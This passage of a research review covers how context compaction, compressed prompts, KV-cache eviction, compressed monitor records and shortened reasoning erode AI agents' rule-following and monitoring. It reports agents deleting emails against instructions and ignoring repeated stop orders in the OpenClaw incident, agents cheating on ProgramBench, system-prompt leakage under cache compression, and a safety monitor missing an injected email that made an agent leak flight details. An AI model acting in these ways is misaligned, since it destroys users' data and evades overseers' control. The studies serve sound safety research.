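The rule's position in the context also mattered. In a test with three models and the five organizational rules, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, because the software did not compact that part. The increase was 50 points for a user's instruction, 45 for a stored memory entry and 33 for a rule in a tool's output. Position also explains the results for methods that cut the history without summarizing it. A method that always kept the oldest turn had no violations, because ConstraintRot puts the rule there. The violation rate was 38 percent for a method that kept only recent turns.

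### Who writes the summary, and how long it is

For the five organizational rules, Chen tested whether the summary or the agent caused violations by having three models continue from one another's summaries. Each violation rate is based on 15 episodes.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

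All three agents mostly obeyed the rules when they received summaries from GLM. GLM broke them in 53 percent of episodes when it received summaries from DeepSeek or Claude, so its good record in the main experiment came from the summaries it wrote. Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, causes the failure. The table supports the claim about the summarizer better than the claim about the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93 percent of episodes and Claude in 33 percent, so the agent matters a good deal when the summary omits the rule.

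Chen tested GLM to separate the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of diluting it in a long context. GLM never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60 percent of cases when a summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. This is good evidence that deletion caused the violations in ConstraintRot. It does not rule out dilution in longer histories, since Qwen and Gemma ignored visible rules in histories about 17 times as long.

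When Chen reduced the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent and the violation rate rose from 7 to 28 percent. A summary's safety also depends on how much history it covers. ConPACT's summaries were typically several hundred tokens long but still lost most rules, because they had to cover 100,000 tokens.

### Putting rules back after compaction

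Since summaries lose rules so easily, both studies tested keeping the rules separately. Wang and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, as an extractor. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds any instruction meant to last to a list. It also reads the previous reply to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward". After each compaction, the software appends the list to the summary.

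| | Rules in the summary | Rules in the list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Asking the summarizer to preserve every lasting constraint helped much less. In the chat setting, it raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The extractor's task is easier because it processes one message at a time and doesn't have to fit constraints and task information within a shared length limit.

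The conditions also favoured the extractor. The inserted rules were explicitly worded to apply for the rest of the session, which is what the extractor looks for. It reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule that arrives in a policy document or a tool's output. It was also least reliable for rules about what the agent may do, missing about 12 percent of them on average and 17 percent in chats. Because it only adds to the list, a rule that the user later withdraws could remain beside its replacement.

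Chen's version, called constraint pinning, keeps the rules outside the summary and inserts them word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. To check that the agents weren't just refusing everything, Chen tested permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase under the limit. The agents completed 99 percent of these with pinning, compared with 90 percent when the rule appeared only in the full history, so the reminder seems to have helped them tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

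With the rule re-inserted, there were no violations in ConstraintRot, but in the inbox experiment the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after a reminder. In ConstraintRot the agent makes one tool call, right after a request that clearly falls under the rule, whereas in the inbox experiment it worked through hundreds of messages on its own, with a reminder only at the start and sometimes a summary that described deletion as the task. Re-inserting a lost rule restores it, but an agent can still fail to follow it over a long task.

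When an agent's context is compacted many times, a rule or fact needs to be re-inserted after every compaction. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to carry ten facts through more than 100 compactions. Without re-insertion, 106 of 108 compacted contexts contained none of the facts, while all 138 contexts with re-insertion contained all ten. The agent without re-insertion eventually built its own memory, so a test of its final report alone would not have shown that the facts had been missing from its contexts.

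The STAR-Guard system in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stores earlier safety constraints but restores only those that apply to the resumed task. This keeps the context shorter, since a long list of rules could itself be a burden, but the system might select the wrong constraints.

Existing services support parts of this approach. Anthropic lets developers pause after a compaction and add instructions before the model continues. OpenAI's automatic compaction re-issues the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format after the compacted item, and preserves tools the developer added during the conversation. The developer would have to extract and restore any rule that a user states in ordinary conversation, because it is not one of these settings.

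### Judges, questions and artificial conditions

The retention figures depend on language models that judge whether a summary still contains a rule. In ConPACT, GPT-5.4 agreed with a human reader on all 50 summaries checked, and a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.5 percent of 1,985 cases. Chen's three judges agreed with one another less often, in 62 to 83 percent of cases, and one of them labelled every rule as dropped. Under majority vote, a rule therefore counted as kept only if both of the other judges labelled it as kept, so the 18 episodes that met this standard are the clearest cases. None of them had violations, compared with 40 percent of the 63 episodes where the rule was dropped. With only 18 episodes, a true violation rate of up to about 15 percent is still plausible when the rule is kept.

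Multiple-choice questions make compliance easy to score, but they also show the model the compliant answer. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test for six rules and let the model write a reply or call a tool instead. After compaction, the model complied in 31.8 percent of these cases, compared with 49.3 percent in the multiple-choice version, so the multiple-choice version had overstated compliance after compaction. When they added the rule after the summary, compliance was 99.7 percent.

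ConPACT's compliance averages include rules unrelated to safety, and one rule tells the agent not to ask for confirmation before running commands. Under that rule, an agent that lists files and asks before deleting them counts as non-compliant, even though it is being more careful. Anyone using ConPACT to assess safety should look at the rules individually.

The researchers made the chat histories by joining unrelated users' conversations on similar topics, so a summarizer might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as irrelevant to the last. This cannot explain the losses in the standard research histories, which are continuous records of single tasks, or in the coding records with natural constraints. The loss also occurs when a model summarizes its own work. The research histories came from gpt-oss-120b, which retained only 8.4 percent of the rules when it summarized those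 histories with Anthropic's prompt.

ConstraintRot's weakness is its tight word limit, which makes losing a rule more likely. The 30 percent violation rate in the main experiment is close to the rate for 15-word summaries and far above the rate for 300-word summaries, although the two tests may not have used the same mix of models and tasks. Chen also tried components from widely used agent software, with 20 runs for each. DeepSeek broke the rule in 65 percent of runs with a LangGraph summarizing component and in 95 percent with one from LangMem. GLM, which had no violations after compaction in the main experiment, broke it in 70 percent of runs with LangMem. A model's good result with one compaction setup is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour with another.

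## Running systems on compressed instructions, caches, trajectories and reasoning

Besides conversations, developers also shorten other material that agents and their monitors work from: an agent's fixed instructions, the model's key-value cache, the records that a safety classifier reads, and the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers have measured how systems behave under each kind of compression, so we can check whether a similarity or accuracy score would have predicted that behavior.

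### Instructions to tool-using agents

An agent's system prompt describes its tools, the arguments they accept, the policies it must follow, the format of its commands, and what to do when a tool fails. The software sends this text with every call, so shortening it saves money. *Control Under Compression* (Hou and Yang, 2026) tests how short the prompt can get before the agent becomes unreliable.

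The study's nine sets of instructions averaged about 1,450 tokens and covered jobs such as exporting personal data, escalating refunds and restocking an inventory. Three Qwen models worked through 225 tasks in simulated environments. A program judged each run by its tool calls, compliance with the policies and the final state of the environment. A run that reached the right answer through a forbidden action counted as a failure.

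With the full instructions, the agents succeeded in 93.8 percent of runs. The table shows their success rates (in percent) when different methods shortened the instructions to a given share of their original length.

| Method | 75% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whole sections | 92.4 | 67.9 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 11.7 |
| Select individual rules by risk, then reword them | 80.4 | 49.5 | 39.0 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
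| Have a language model rewrite the text | 92.7 | 37.8 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Keep only the beginning | 55.4 | 22.1 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| LLMLingua (drop single tokens) | – | 10.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 75 percent of the original length, keeping whole sections or rewriting the text lowered the success rate by about one point and made runs 17 to 19 percent cheaper. Below that, the method mattered more than the length. At the 35 percent setting, both methods produced texts of about 503 tokens, but agents succeeded more than twice as often with whole sections as with rewritten text. Hou and Yang suggest that keeping whole sections in their original order preserves the connections between a tool's description and the policies and procedures for using it.

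LLMLingua, the predecessor of the token-dropping method in ConPACT, did far worse than expected from the length of its output. At the 50 percent setting, its texts averaged 607 tokens, but none of the nine texts kept all the tool names and other identifiers that the commands had to contain exactly. In nearly half of the runs using these texts, the software could not parse the agent's command.

Hou and Yang conclude that semantic similarity is not enough to judge this kind of compression. Their evidence is indirect because they did not calculate similarity scores. Of 9,992 failed runs, about 80 percent failed in a tool call and 20 percent failed because of an unreadable command. A reworded instruction can mean almost the same as the original and still contain the wrong name for an argument, an error that would probably have little effect on an embedding of the whole text.

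Counting the rules that survive compression is a more targeted check, but it has problems too. For the method that selects individual rules, the risk-weighted share of rules kept had a correlation of 0.67 with success. This figure comes from 45 texts of five lengths, and both quantities fall as the text gets shorter, so length alone may explain part of the correlation. At the 75 percent setting, this method had room for every rule it classed as essential, yet agents did 12 points worse than with a plain rewrite.

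The results also varied widely between agents. At 35 percent, selecting rules beat rewriting by 84 points for an agent that triages incidents but lost to it by 23 points for one that delegates access. With only nine agents, the average advantage of 19 points could be due to chance (95 percent interval −0.6 to 40.6). Hou and Yang therefore recommend testing each set of instructions separately instead of adopting a general compression ratio.

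These success rates don't measure safety. An agent that produces unreadable commands fails at its task without doing any harm, and the failure categories don't show how many failed tool calls were attempts at something forbidden. A developer worried about policy violations would have to count them separately.

### The key-value cache

To produce a token, each attention component in a language model computes a query vector q and compares it with the stored key kᵢ of every earlier token. Its output is a weighted average of the stored values vᵢ:

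output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The key determines how much weight a token gets, and the value is what the token contributes. Evicting a token removes it from both sums, and the weights of the remaining tokens grow so that they still add up to 1.

Eviction methods differ in how they choose which tokens to keep:

| Method | Tokens it keeps |
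|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | the first few and the most recent |
| H2O | those with the most attention in total so far |
| TOVA | those with the highest current attention |
| SnapKV | those to which the last few tokens attend most |
| K-Norm | those with short key vectors, which tend to attract more attention |

None of these methods checks whether a token belongs to a prohibition. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested all five on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained a defence, which told the model not to disclose its instructions, and a directive, which told it how to answer, for example in which language. They compressed the cache of the system prompt and then sent either an ordinary request or a request to repeat all previous instructions. They measured leakage by how much of the directive's wording appeared in the reply in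 the same order.

When the defence came first, the models generally kept following the directive even at high compression, but leakage rose sharply. A cache that no longer protected the system prompt would therefore have passed an accuracy test on ordinary requests. At very high compression, leakage fell again because the model had lost the directive and could not repeat it. Someone who looked only at the leakage score might think the defence was working again.

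Cache compression can remove most of one instruction's entries while keeping most of another's. Suppose a system prompt has 50 tokens of defence followed by 50 tokens of directive, and StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 46. The defence then keeps 8 percent of its cache entries and the directive 92 percent. Chen and colleagues measured the same kind of imbalance. It was especially strong for StreamingLLM and SnapKV, the methods most likely to leak the prompt. When the researchers put the directive first, the models soon stopped following it instead.

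Keeping equal shares of the two parts is not enough to prevent leakage. K-Norm evicted tokens from both almost evenly but still caused a lot of leakage, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its choice of tokens within each part.

The researchers tested two remedies at the same overall compression. Fair eviction applies the existing method to the two instructions separately and keeps the same fraction of each. Whitelisting protects chosen tokens, in this case the words that forbid disclosure and the refusal sentence the model should use. Each remedy's score is the average of its gain in directive accuracy and its reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For StreamingLLM on Llama, fair eviction scored 0.22 and whitelisting 0.20. For H2O on the same model, fair eviction scored 0.006 ± 0.013, which may be no improvement. Both remedies require someone to mark the instructions or words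 in advance, which is harder when the software evicts entries during a conversation.

Later work has tried to account for safety when choosing which tokens to keep. *AnchorKV* (2026) adds a term to the retention rule based on a harm-associated direction in key space. Strengthening this term does not always make the model safer. At one high setting, harmful requests succeeded 78 percent of the time, more often than with the unmodified eviction method.

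*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) instead limits how often eviction makes a request's result materially worse than it would be with the full cache. This is more useful to a developer than a memory target, but the limit applies across all requests, so a rule that matters in one request out of a thousand could fail every time it matters without exceeding a limit of 1 percent.

The outcome also depends on how the tester recognizes a refusal. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026), each prompt starts with safety instructions, continues with 2,048 tokens of harmless filler and ends with a harmful request. The main test keeps only the first four cache entries and the last 30 percent, which removes almost all entries for the safety instructions. Several monitors score the same Qwen2.5-3B replies to 200 requests. Stock refusal phrases became less common in this test, but the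 ratings from safety classifiers held up.

A tester who searched only for refusal phrases would therefore have overestimated the loss of safety. The model may have stayed safe because of its training, or because later cache entries still contained traces of the instructions. If training was the reason, it would not equally protect a local rule, such as a ban on disclosing the system prompt.

### Agent records read by a safety classifier

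A monitor that reads the record of an agent's actions may have to find evidence spread over many steps. For example, searching for patients with a certain diagnosis and sending an email can each be legitimate, but emailing the list of patients may not be. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for such cases that compresses the record but also keeps the original.

One language model, the compressor, processes the whole record followed by 16 trained query vectors. Its activations at those 16 positions form the compressed version. A second model, the reader, receives both the full record and the compressed version, and a linear classifier on top of the reader estimates the probability that the record is unsafe. Hong and colleagues reject judging from the compressed version alone because compression discards details, which may include the decisive evidence. They use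 the compressed version only to direct the reader to the relevant parts of the full record.

The table compares TRACE with two other monitors built on Qwen3-8B. MAGE keeps a written memory of up to 512 tokens, which it updates as the agent works.

| Accuracy (%) | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on labelled records | 80.2 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| MAGE | 83.1 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
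| TRACE | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.4 |

When Hong and colleagues replaced the trained query vectors with random ones, accuracy on ASSEBench fell from 91.6 to 70.8 percent. When they removed the compressed version, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4 to 47.9 percent, even though the reader still had the full record. They take this as evidence that the compressed version is critical.

The fall to 47.9 percent reflects the reader's limits more than the record's. The reader's language model stays frozen, so without the compressed version only the linear classifier can adapt to the task. A fine-tuned copy of the same model reached 92.4 percent without any compressed version, so the record contained the necessary information, but the frozen reader could not use it. This looks like what Li and Shen call an accessibility gap.

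A better test replaced each record's vectors with those of another record that had the same label and a similar length. Accuracy on Pre-Ex-Bench fell from 92.1 to 82.5 percent, and the share of unsafe records that the classifier caught fell from 89.3 to 76.2 percent. The swap would have made no difference if the vectors contained only a verdict, so they must also carry information about the particular record. But the reader had the full record in all of these tests, so they do not show how well it would do with the vectors alone. The case against using only the vectors rests on the argument about lost details.

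The results for MAGE are more informative about written summaries. As the context grew from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's score on a test called LongSafety fell from about 78 to 55 percent, while TRACE's fell from 79 to 76. The test put the most relevant paragraphs first, which is not how evidence normally arrives. Hong and colleagues therefore also grouped ordinary LongSafety cases by the kind of evidence they contain:

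| Accuracy by type of evidence (%) | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| A few risky passages in a long harmless text | 61.3 | 70.1 |
| An early clue whose meaning becomes clear later | 51.8 | 71.2 |
| Passages that are harmful only in combination | 49.6 | 69.5 |

MAGE performed worst when a passage mattered only in light of another. Like compaction, it has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. These figures come from benchmarks, so they are not error rates for summaries used to monitor deployed models.

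TRACE can reach the wrong verdict even with access to the full record. In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email. The email contained an instruction to send details of the user's upcoming flight to a third party, and the agent did so. TRACE classified the record as safe. TRACE also saves no memory, because it keeps the original record. Its memory use peaked at 31.9 gigabytes, compared with 15.4 for the fine-tuned classifier.

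### Shortened chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Developers can shorten it by training the model to reason more briefly, removing tokens, or adding "Be concise." to the system prompt. They usually check only whether the model still solves its tasks. Zeng, Chen and colleagues measured safety separately in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026).

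They used two safety tests. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, and a classifier called Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response was safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a set of harmful tasks an agent completes, so a lower score is better. MMLU-ProX measures accuracy on knowledge questions in 29 languages. The most detailed comparison used Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Reasoning tokens on HarmBench | Safe responses, HarmBench (%) | Harmful tasks completed, AgentHarm (%) | Accuracy, MMLU-ProX (%) |
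|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 682 | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| L1-Exact | 553 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 |
| L1-Max | 505 | 58.0 | 61.3 | 67.2 |
| "Be concise." | 880 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 |
| Preference training | 648 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 65.6 |

The two L1 versions, which use reinforcement learning to control reasoning length, answered more knowledge questions correctly than the original model, but their rate of safe responses was about ten points lower. TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning, had the lowest accuracy but the smallest loss of safety on HarmBench. A developer choosing by accuracy would have preferred either L1 version to TokenSkip.

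Reasoning length was also a poor guide to safety. TokenSkip produced the shortest reasoning on HarmBench, while the prompt "Be concise." lengthened the reasoning and still reduced the share of safe responses.

Mathematics scores can be equally uninformative. Zeng and colleagues trained the last version in the table on pairs of responses in which the better one was also shorter. It solved 94.8 percent of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.5 percent for the original, and its reasoning on mathematics tests was 19 percent shorter. Its share of safe responses on HarmBench was 3.8 percentage points lower. That is a difference of only 15 requests, and Llama Guard disagreed with human annotators in about 10 percent of 513 audited cases, so it may be noise. The L1 versions each gave about 40 fewer safe responses, a drop that is less likely to be noise.

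Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. Training may overwrite what the model learned about safety, or shorter reasoning may leave less room to consider whether a request is harmful. Their results for the prompt "Be concise." fit neither explanation well, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights and the reasoning on harmful requests got longer.

Shorter reasoning does not always reduce safety. Zeng and colleagues also merged a DeepSeek model with another model in several ways to shorten its reasoning. One merged version used 224 reasoning tokens on HarmBench instead of 1,378, and its share of safe responses rose from 71.5 to 75.2 percent. But both safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model could also improve its score by refusing more requests of all kinds.

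A score that combines safety with brevity can hide a serious loss. Zeng and colleagues propose an efficiency score in which any value above 1 counts as a net benefit:

E = (score / original score)² × √(original length / length)

For a version of QwQ-32B trained to reason more briefly, the share of safe responses fell from 64.2 to 54.2 percent and the length from 1,718 to 847 tokens. The formula gives 0.71 × 1.42, or about 1.02, which counts as a slight improvement despite the ten-point drop in safe responses. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting the original differences alongside the score.

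### A driving policy that acts on its own results

In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) directly compared compressed policies' closeness to the original with their outcomes. They compressed the decision-making network rather than its input, so their study is evidence about testing methods, not about what a compressed representation retains.

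The network receives 29 numbers that describe the lane, the car's motion, pedestrians and stop signs, and it outputs a speed and a turning rate. The researchers pruned it from 73,986 parameters to 6,210, trained the smaller network to imitate the original, and then stored its parameters at lower precision. Each version drove each of five simulated courses eight times. To pass a course, a version had to meet fixed limits on collisions, lane keeping, stopping and progress.

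| Version | Courses passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 0 of 5 | left the lane or ran the stop line |
| Pruned, then trained to imitate the original on all courses | 5 of 5 | – |
| The same, converted to 8 bits | 3 of 5 | stopped at the line and never restarted |
| The same, trained further for 8 bits | 3 of 5 | drove through the stop line |
| The same, converted to 16 bits | 5 of 5 | – |
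| Original size, converted to 8 bits | 5 of 5 | – |

Irfan and colleagues also measured how closely each version's actions matched the original network's. A test based on this measure would have ranked the version that drove through the stop line above the one that stayed at the line, although the first is more dangerous. It would also have rejected the full-size 8-bit network, which passed every course.

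They conclude that closeness of actions predicted none of the results. It was a poor way to choose between versions, but one of their measurements shows that it gave some warning about individual courses. For the version that never restarted, the correlation between its turning rate and the original's stayed above the acceptance threshold on the three courses the version passed and fell below it on the two it failed.

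An average over actions can miss these failures because each action changes what the network receives next. At the point of failure, the commanded speed was zero for the car that never restarted and 0.077 metres per second for the car that crossed the line, on a scale up to 0.4. The network can correct an error of that size a moment later in ordinary lane following, but at a stop line the same error can make the difference between waiting and crossing.

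Eight runs without a failure in the driving test are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent, so passing a course is weak evidence that a version is safe.

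## Long agent runs, real sessions and a reported incident

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far to expose a particular kind of loss. Less evidence comes from ordinary work, and it includes long benchmark runs in which agents compacted their context many times, records of programmers working with coding agents, and a widely reported incident.

### The OpenClaw incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that her agent had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is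 talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

Yue also posted screenshots of the chat, which Willison (2026) describes on his weblog. They show the agent running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on. She finally killed its processes on the computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but in a later message, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent mentioned hundreds of emails trashed or archived.

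The cause of the deletions is uncertain. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. That fits the facts, but the screenshots show the chat rather than the summary, so they do not show whether the instruction survived. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

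Losing the original instruction also cannot explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The software may not have delivered them until the agent had finished its current series of commands, or the model may have received them and carried on anyway. When Yue later asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer whether or not the summary contained it. The reply therefore does not disprove her explanation, even though it seems to contradict it.

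Wang and colleagues' simulated inbox experiment makes Yue's account plausible, because the agent deleted emails much more often when the summary had lost the rule. But the agent sometimes deleted emails even after a reminder, so the experiment cannot establish what happened in Yue's case.

Incident databases add little to the evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) rests on one press report, states that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, and attributes the compaction explanation to Yue. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* states that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Its text is labelled AI-generated and does not mention compaction. A search of the two databases for failures caused by compaction would find this case only in the first, so such databases are a poor basis for estimating how often these failures happen.

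The test inbox covered the right rule and decision, and the agent passed for weeks, but the inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction. A test has to run long enough for compaction to happen, preferably more than once. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding agent workloads, found at least one compaction in 9.7 percent of sessions. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and a few had more than 30.

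### Task scores with early and late compaction

Salle and colleagues studied repeated compaction in long runs, using a single scaffold, OpenCode, so that differences between scaffolds would not affect the results. They used three benchmarks:

- PaperBench, in which an agent replicates a machine-learning paper from scratch and a judge scores its code against a rubric
- ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read, and the score is the share of tests passed
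- PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours to train a small language model, and the score is that model's result on a standard test

They varied the compaction threshold, the number of tokens at which the software compacts the context, from 160,000 to 380,000.

| Model | Context window | Compactions per run at 160,000 | Compactions per run at 380,000 | Effect of a low threshold on task scores |
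|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 4.9 | 0.7 | no clear effect |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.05 million | 15.1 | 2.0 | no clear effect |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 | worse on PaperBench |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench scores hardly changed. The PostTrainBench results were too variable to support a conclusion for any model. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely filled enough of its context to trigger compaction.

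Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows may have had more training in continuing from a summary, but they could not separate the two explanations. The highest compaction threshold tested was only 38 percent of the larger windows, so the results do not cover compaction when such a window is nearly full, which is when most scaffolds trigger it.

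They then compared five compaction methods at the lowest threshold. The baseline was a summary written by the model doing the task. The other methods changed one thing each, and none clearly improved on the baseline. This table gives the PaperBench results:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own summary | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Clear old tool outputs as well | about the same | about the same | about the same |
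| Save a full copy of the context to disk | about the same | about the same | 0.24 |
| Remove old reasoning before summarizing | no lower | 0.43 | no lower |
| Have Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | about the same | 0.43 | 0.18 |

A developer who tested the cheaper summarizer only with Opus would have seen no problem and might then have used it with GPT-5.4, where it lowered the score by 16 points. Keeping a copy of the full history on disk discards nothing, but surprisingly it did not help the agents, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. These comparisons used two runs per task and setting, on three papers, so differences of a few points mean little.

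### Rules missing from ProgramBench summaries

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program's source or binary into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation rather than a wrapper around the original. The rules appear only in the first user message, which OpenCode's summary replaces, so after a compaction the agent has the rules only if the summary restates them.

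The summarization prompt explicitly told the model to include constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed widely:

| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
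| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise over a run to each summary building on the last, but part of it probably comes from the mix of models. The two GPT models compacted more often than Opus at low thresholds, so they would account for a larger share of the late summaries. They also dropped more rules than Opus, and both already averaged more than one dropped rule at the first compaction.

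A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which rules were missing. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had counted a rule as kept and the researcher counted it as missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

For GPT-5.4, the task scores gave no reason to prefer the highest threshold to the lowest, although the lowest led to seven or eight times as many compactions and most of its summaries lacked at least one rule. ProgramBench's tests check only whether the new program behaves like the original, so the scores could not reveal the missing rules. Breaking those rules can raise the score, because an agent that downloads the original source and submits it may pass more tests than an honest one.

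To see what the ordinary scores missed, Salle and colleagues rescored runs on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving 0 to every run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agent had compacted. The adjusted scores were 0.03 below average for runs with no compaction, 0.14 below for runs with four to seven, and 0.28 below for runs with 32 or more. This does not prove that compaction caused the violations, because longer runs have both more compactions and more time to break a rule. Each group also had at most three violating runs per model.

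The same problem can arise in training. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to compact and what to write, and rewards it for succeeding at the final task. The software keeps the original task text unchanged, which would preserve ProgramBench's rules. But it doesn't protect a rule that the user adds later, and the reward encourages the agent to keep that rule only if losing it makes the task more likely to fail.

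### What an agent can recover from its files

After a compaction, a coding agent can open its half-finished files and run the tests to find out what remains to be done, even if the summary describes the progress badly.

Those files would not reveal a ban on using the internet, because a program written without downloads looks the same whether the agent was forbidden to download anything or had no need to. The agent also has no particular reason to look for the rule, because a summary that omits it contains no sign that anything is missing. This may be why a full copy of the old context is of limited use. The copy contains the rules, but the agent has to decide to read it.

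The same asymmetry exists in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, right after a compaction it re-reads up to five of the session's most recently modified files, which are likely to contain the current work. A rule given only in conversation survives only if the summary includes it, whereas a rule in the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, persists across compactions. Rules that apply only to certain folders load when the agent opens a matching file, so compaction can remove them until the agent opens such a file again.

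OpenClaw has a similar file, MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue's instruction was only in the chat, while anything in MEMORY.md effectively survives compaction. The agent added her rule to the file after the deletions.

The ProgramBench figures may not apply to other scaffolds, because scaffolds differ in what they restore. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI re-inserts its initial context around a compaction. Google's Gemini CLI was the only agent in the survey that checked its own compaction.

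### Constraints from real coding sessions

Benchmarks usually state the objective once and involve no further user input. To find out what compaction drops when people keep giving instructions, Salle and colleagues sampled 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of transcripts from real coding sessions. Each sampled session had at least one compaction. A language model extracted 269 constraints from users that were still in force, and a judge then looked for each one in the next summary.

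| Type of constraint | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | do not touch a certain file | 36.8% |
| All constraints | – | 19% |

The types most likely to matter for safety are process instructions, such as a requirement to wait for approval, and scope exclusions, such as a ban on changing something. Summaries dropped each of these about six times as often as feature requirements. The overall figure doesn't show this difference because feature requirements made up more than a third of the sample.

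The percentages come from small samples. For example, 35.9 percent of process instructions is 14 out of 39. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter and counted 24.5 percent of all constraints as dropped. Both judges found that feature requirements were dropped least often, but they ranked process instructions and scope exclusions in opposite order.

The difference between types of constraint within SWE-chat is more informative than the gap between its overall retention of 81 percent and the 28.6 percent that the best method reached in Wang and colleagues' test on coding records. The studies used different models, scaffolds and kinds of constraint. The SWE-chat judge also counted a constraint as retained if the summary clearly implied it, whereas the ProgramBench judge required an explicit statement.

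### Violations before and after a rule disappears

A missing rule matters only if the agent later breaks it. In their main text, Salle and colleagues write that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules cannot explain how it started. Their more detailed analysis supports this for only one of the three models:

| Runs in which the agent broke a rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
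|---|---|---|---|
| First violation before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After compaction, rule still in the summary | 0 | 0 | 3 |
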